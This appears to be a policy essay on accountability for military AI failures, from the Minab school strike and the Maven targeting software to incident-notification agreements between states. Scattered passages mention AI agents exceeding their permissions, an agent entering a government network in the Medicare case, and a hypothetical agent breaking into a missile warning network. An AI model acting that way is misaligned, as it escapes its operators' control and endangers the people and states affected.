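There may have been time to redirect the missile that hit the school. The first airstrikes began at 9:45 a.m. local time, staff were phoning parents by 10, and the missile hit a little less than an hour later, according to Bethune (2026). A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one launched from 800 kilometres away takes about 55 minutes to arrive, and operators can redirect newer versions in flight. But the launch point is not public, and nobody at Central Command is known to have had any doubt about the target that would have given them a reason to redirect the missile.

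Reports also differ on the interval between the blasts. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Survivors told a court of three successive blasts, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. If the gap was 40 minutes, a drone or satellite image of the first strike might have led someone to call off the next.

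A hold before launch would have been far more useful. Central Command could have kept each target off the list until someone had compared its record with a recent image. If each comparison takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets need about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. If only 300 of the records are more than two years old, 13 analysts could check just those in one shift. The 20 minutes is a guess, and a shortage of trained staff could make even 13 analysts hard to find. But any targets not checked in time could have waited until the second day, since long-standing buildings would still be there.

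### Records that would settle the AI's role

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The history of the Minab entry in Maven | Whether a person or the software proposed the site for the first day |
| The ranking and its inputs | Why the site ranked so high |
| The screens that reviewers saw | Whether Maven displayed the age of the image and the date of the last review |
| The list of connected databases | Whether Maven could have read the 2019 note |
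| Drafts of the legal justification | Whether a model wrote it, and what a lawyer changed |
| Times at which reviewers opened and approved the file | Whether they had minutes or seconds |
| Training material and contracts | Whether anyone had told staff that Maven would catch stale intelligence |

The second row could also resolve a disagreement between the published accounts. According to the UN mission, American intelligence suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg mentioned only the old classification. Both may be true, but a specific tip about a commander would mean that the decision to target the school came mainly from people rather than the software.

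Investigators could then rerun the February target data through the version of Maven in use at the time, once with its AI ranking on and once with it off. If the school is on the first day's list in both runs, the ranking did not put it there. Investigators could also run Palantir's new checks on the same data. If the checks flag the school, that would suggest they work only if they don't also flag a large share of the other targets.

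### Compared with Kunduz and Kabul

Central Command has investigated mistaken strikes before, and has usually told the public more. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without loading the list, and headquarters did not match the coordinates to the hospital in time.

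Within eight weeks, the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, gave reporters a detailed timeline. The charity had phoned an American officer 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing on its own. Because Campbell made the timeline public, people who design procedures for calling off a strike can learn from that delay.

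On 29 August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Its operators had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing he was a bomber. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the error 19 days later, after journalists had investigated. An Air Force general who reviewed the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge its assumptions. The Biden administration then built up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

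| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public admission of a mistaken American strike | 3 days | 19 days | No formal acceptance of responsibility |
| Official findings | Redacted report of more than 3,000 pages after about 7 months | Spoken summary after about 2 months, with the full review classified | Unpublished after 9 months |
| Discipline | 16 people, none prosecuted | None | None announced |

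Both earlier reviews gave other units something to act on soon after the strikes, although they fell short on accountability. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry into Kunduz and did not get one, and The New York Times had to sue for documents on Kabul. The Minab inquiry may have produced better analysis than either, and a long investigation is reasonable when more than 1,000 targets passed through the same process in days. But once investigators have finished, further delay only keeps the findings from people who could use them. Other commands also use Maven, and the Pentagon was pushing all the services to adopt it by September.

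According to Lawfare, the Minab inquiry is a command investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, which means that a commander orders it and that it can recommend further action. Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead it. That is better than choosing one of the planners' colleagues, but the command whose orders are in question still set up the inquiry, as at Port Shuaiba.

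Congress may force some disclosure. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. The Pentagon could put off the House deadline, because it decides when the report is complete. Officials involved in the inquiry said in September that it was nearly complete, but a month later the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

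## Sharing lessons despite secrecy, and warning other states

Suppose the inquiry into the patrol boat collision confirms that the recognition software mistakes unlit wooden boats for buoys. Every crew that uses the software needs to know this immediately, and so does the Army if it bought the same software for river patrols. But an enemy who reads the finding will learn how to get close to an American patrol without setting off an alarm.

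Disconnected systems, as well as secrecy, can keep a lesson from the people who need it. The 2019 note about the Minab site, for instance, was in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database.

### Releasing part of a finding

The usual solution is to write more than one version of the finding. Intelligence agencies often put a "tear line" in a secret report, with a less sensitive version below it for a wider audience. The patrol boat finding could have four versions.

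| Form | What it might contain | Who could use it | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified annex | The software version, the error rate and the lighting in which it fails | Cleared engineers, commanders and congressional staff | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Alert to all users of the model | "Do not rely on version 4.2 to identify small craft at night. Check by radar." | Every crew with the software | Which version to exploit, if the alert leaks |
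| Summary without the system's name | "A system confused small boats with fixed objects because its training images included few unlit boats." | Anyone who builds or tests similar software | That some American system has this weakness |
| Annual statistics | "14 recognition errors, 3 of which needed a department-wide response" | Congress and researchers | Almost nothing |

The alert is the most urgent and, because thousands of people may receive it, probably the most likely to leak, so it should leave out the cause. The summary can wait until engineers have corrected the fault, just as security researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish a software flaw. Removing a system's name protects it only if the description could fit several systems. If the navy has just one kind of uncrewed patrol boat, a summary about "an uncrewed patrol boat" identifies it.

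Keeping a flaw secret also protects less when a military system uses a commercial model. An enemy can buy access to the public version and look for the same flaw, while American units that were never alerted to it keep trusting the model.

The House bill's yearly report combines two of these forms. According to the House Armed Services Committee's print, the secretary of defense would report to the congressional defence committees each year from 2027 to 2031. The report would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities and how many fell into each of the three response levels. It would also summarise trends, recurring risks and corrective actions, and recommend any changes to testing, buying, cybersecurity or deployment. The main text would have to be unclassified, but the secretary could add a classified annex.

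The bill does not require the department to publish the unclassified report, so outsiders might see it only if a committee released it. The department could also satisfy the bill with a page of totals and put every useful detail in the annex. Congress could prevent this by requiring the unclassified part to count incidents by type of failure, such as wrong labels, lost links and agents that exceeded their permissions. An enemy would learn very little from such counts, and less than from the accident rates the Air Force already publishes for individual types of aircraft.

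An annual report is also too slow to protect a crew. For faster warnings, the bill relies on its designated official, who would issue alerts and guidance "as appropriate". The bill does not require the official to check that anyone received an alert or acted on it.

### Sharing between the services

The armed services have trouble sharing lessons even about ordinary accidents. In 2018 the GAO found that their safety centres did not collect aviation accident data in a standard way, which made it harder for the Pentagon to find causes common to all the services. A commission that Congress set up to study military aviation safety reported in 2020 that accidents had killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft between 2013 and 2018. It recommended a joint council with the authority to set common standards.

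Congress created the Joint Safety Council in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. It brings together the services' safety chiefs under the deputy secretary of defense, and its job includes standardising accident data and looking for trends across the services. Before the council existed, an analyst checking whether Army and Navy pilots were making the same mistake might first have had to reconcile two sets of accident categories.

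The council has not solved the problem. In December 2025 the GAO reported that the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, which all fly the V-22 Osprey, had not consistently shared accident and hazard reports, emergency procedures or maintenance data for the aircraft. Sharing should be easy in this case, because the three services know they fly the same aircraft and one office manages the programme. Two services that use the same AI model inside differently named products may not even know that the model is the same.

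The council's data would also miss most AI near misses, because an error such as mislabelling a clinic does not in itself injure anyone or damage equipment. The House bill's central programme would fill that gap, provided it used the same names for units, equipment and causes as the accident records. Otherwise, investigators might not connect a drone crash recorded in one database with earlier warnings about its software in another. Safety investigations are also confidential, so the engineers and buyers who handle AI incidents may not be able to see a safety board's analysis.

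### What public databases can show

Researchers outside government have tried to collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The OECD runs a monitor based on press articles, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, considers both better suited to public accountability than to government use because their scope and reliability are limited.

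These limits are severe for defence. The databases can record a failure like the Minab strike, which killed many people in a place journalists could investigate. They can preserve conflicting accounts, and they make it harder for a government to claim that nothing similar has happened before. But they cannot include near misses on classified networks, and they lack figures on how often armed forces use a system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

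Some entries do not record failures. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) classifies news of possible safety talks as an "AI hazard". The AI-generated explanation is that nobody had yet been harmed but that AI could plausibly cause military escalation. Counting such entries to find out whether military AI is becoming more dangerous would partly measure how much newspapers write about it.

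### Four agreements on warning other states

Warning a foreign government may be more urgent than adding a report to a database. If a drone strays over a border, its owner knows, or can soon find out, that nobody ordered it there, but the other government sees only an intruder. Cold War governments faced the same problem with aircraft, ships and missiles, and their agreements differed on what should trigger a warning.

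The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), between the United States and the Soviet Union, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. Urgent messages go mainly by the "hot line" between the two governments. In less clear cases, each side must avoid actions that the other could misinterpret, but it does not have to send a notice.

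The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement addressed dangerous behaviour between the American and Soviet navies, which had been bumping and buzzing each other's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and officers meet every year to review how the agreement is working. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

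Navies often used the attachés' channel to complain about the other side's conduct rather than to admit their own mistakes. In April 1980, US Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché that Soviet forces had broken the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting. Such complaints are still useful because they let a commander find out whether the other side meant to be aggressive.

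The third agreement followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until two days after the explosion, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must "forthwith" notify the countries an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The state first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then its known or assumed cause. Every member must keep a contact point available at all times.

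The convention's list of covered facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located" but not nuclear weapons. States may report other accidents voluntarily. China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States declared that they were ready to do so, according to a statement by Egypt in the IAEA's records.

The US–Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989) comes closest to the case of a stray drone. It covers forces that enter the other side's territory unintentionally or because of circumstances beyond their control. The intruders must keep trying to make contact on radio frequencies the treaty specifies, then either leave or go to a place the other side chooses. The host must look after them, protect their equipment and help with repairs. The treaty also covers interference with command networks, and it set up a joint commission to meet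 at least once a year.

| Agreement | What triggers a notice | Who sends it | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, nuclear accidents | A possible detonation, or a warning-system alarm, that risks nuclear war | Either government, mainly by hot line | Conventional weapons, and nuclear accidents that do not risk war |
| 1972, incidents at sea | A planned action that endangers ships or aircraft, or an incident afterwards | The navy concerned, with attachés for incidents | Events on land or in territorial waters |
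| 1986, nuclear accidents | A release that may cross a border | The state responsible for the facility | Nuclear weapons, except voluntarily |
| 1989, dangerous activities | Unintended entry into the other's territory | The forces that entered, by radio | Wartime |

### Which would fit an AI system

The 1989 treaty is the best model for handling a drone that crosses a border by mistake, but it assumes that the intruder has a crew. A drone cannot ask for instructions, so the duty to call would have to pass to its operator, who may have lost contact with it and be unsure where it is. The treaty also refers to unintentional actions by personnel. Lawyers might dispute whether a software fault qualifies, so a new agreement should explicitly cover software faults.

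A warning that has to pass through both capitals may arrive too late. Suppose a drone boat enters another country's territorial waters, 12 nautical miles from the coast, and heads for shore at 30 knots. It will arrive in 24 minutes. If the operator takes five minutes to notice, her commanders take ten to approve a warning and the two capitals take ten to pass it on, the coastguard will hear about the boat one minute after it lands. If she may instead call the coastguard directly on the marine emergency channel, and the call takes a minute, the coastguard will have 18 minutes to clear the harbour.

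By contrast, a cruise missile fired by mistake covers the same 12 miles in about 90 seconds, so a warning will usually arrive after the explosion and serve mainly to prevent retaliation. That requires a message from one government to another, as in the 1971 agreement, with the same duty to make the weapon harmless if that is still possible. The 1971 trigger is too narrow to copy because it applies only if there is a risk of nuclear war, but it would already cover one kind of AI accident between Washington and Moscow. If an AI agent broke into a missile warning network, the victim might have to report signs of interference even before anyone knew the cause.

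The 1986 convention offers the best trigger for warnings about incidents in computer networks. The trigger depends on what may happen in another country, so a government need not establish the cause before it sends a notice. An AI version might require a warning whenever a system, without its owner's approval, has damaged, entered or fired on another state's territory, forces or networks, or may be about to. Any workable agreement would still leave gaps, because a government will not report, for example, that its secret surveillance drone has broken down over a rival's missile base.

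### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

No international rule on military AI yet requires such warnings. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 54 other countries now support it, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. The declaration calls on states to have safeguards against failures, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

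That wording makes deactivation an example rather than a requirement. The declaration is not legally binding, sets no standard for how quickly or reliably deactivation must work, and does not require states to tell each other about failures. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Its main value is giving 55 governments a shared starting point for something more precise.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons could produce binding rules, but not soon. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the protocol on scattered mines. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a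 binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations.

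The experts could follow the mine protocol and set numerical limits for deactivation, such as the share of weapons that may keep running after a set time. States can test compliance on a range without revealing an operation. A duty to warn other states would probably be harder to agree on, because a warning would reveal to a rival where a weapon was and that it failed.

### A US–China channel for AI incidents

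After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" with China. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase but with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement defined an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step was to agree protocols for threats, Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported. His examples included uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, but not military malfunctions.

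The channel was still a goal rather than a working system when Bessent left for the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After that meeting he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would not help much with accidents, because it applies to decisions to launch an operation, not to malfunctions.

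Lawfare gives the example of an American drone that malfunctions or loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military might want to use the channel to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behaviour is unintended. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings to agree definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt existing defence channels for physical military systems, and model the whole arrangement on the two countries' maritime safety talks.

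China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel that closes whenever relations are bad will be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Routine use may help, because staff who exchange test messages and minor notices every week are more likely to answer in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up separate centres for routine notifications in the 1980s and kept the hot line for their leaders.

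Supporters and critics disagree mainly about who would benefit. Critics argue that talks encourage concessions to Beijing, and that an agreement would constrain the United States more because China has a poor record of keeping promises such as its 2015 cybersecurity deal. CNAS replies that talks can carry firm messages as well as friendly ones, and that exchanging views would help each side tell accidents from deliberate attacks. The objection about constraints is weaker for a notification channel than for limits on weapons, because a notice does not restrict what either side can build. A notice can still reveal secrets, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

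Triolo also pointed out that each country first needs rules that make its own AI companies report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia. If the agent had entered a Chinese government network instead, Washington could have warned Beijing during those weeks only if the company had told Washington. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an agent, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices, but it would leave out cases where an agent enters a military network without damaging anything, and the other side could easily mistake such an intrusion for preparation for war.

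### Would a state admit a fault?

Governments hate to admit mistakes, especially to rivals, which is an obvious reason to doubt all these schemes, but they have admitted them when silence was more dangerous. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy answered the same day, expressed regret and blamed a serious navigational error.

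On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile crashed in Pakistan, another nuclear power. Two days later India said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused an accidental launch, and called the event deeply regrettable. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

Both governments admitted what had happened only after the other side raised it. Pakistan announced the missile's arrival the day before India's admission and complained that India had not used their hotline. These cases are therefore good evidence that a state will explain an incident its rival has already seen, but weak evidence that it will disclose one its rival has not seen. This limitation matters less because the incidents most likely to start a war are those a rival can see.

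Getting the rival to believe the explanation is harder. In February 2023 China said a balloon over the United States was a civilian airship that wind had blown off course, and expressed regret. The United States called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction and British ministers publicly accepted this, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had thought he had permission to fire. If the BBC is right, the excuse was false, although it may have helped both governments avoid a confrontation.

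AI will make that excuse easier to use, since nobody outside can inspect the software. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a drone's incursion was deliberate. It expects the owner to claim a malfunction after 95% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate incursions. Once the owner makes the claim, the chance that the incursion was deliberate is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

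so the claim has changed almost nothing. Now suppose the owner also calls the rest of its drones back to base, where the other side can see them. If owners who claim a malfunction would do this after 70% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate incursions, the chance falls to about 5%. Grounding the fleet costs the owner something, and an attacker would rarely want to pay it. A state that can stop its own systems quickly is therefore also better able to convince a rival that it did not mean to attack.
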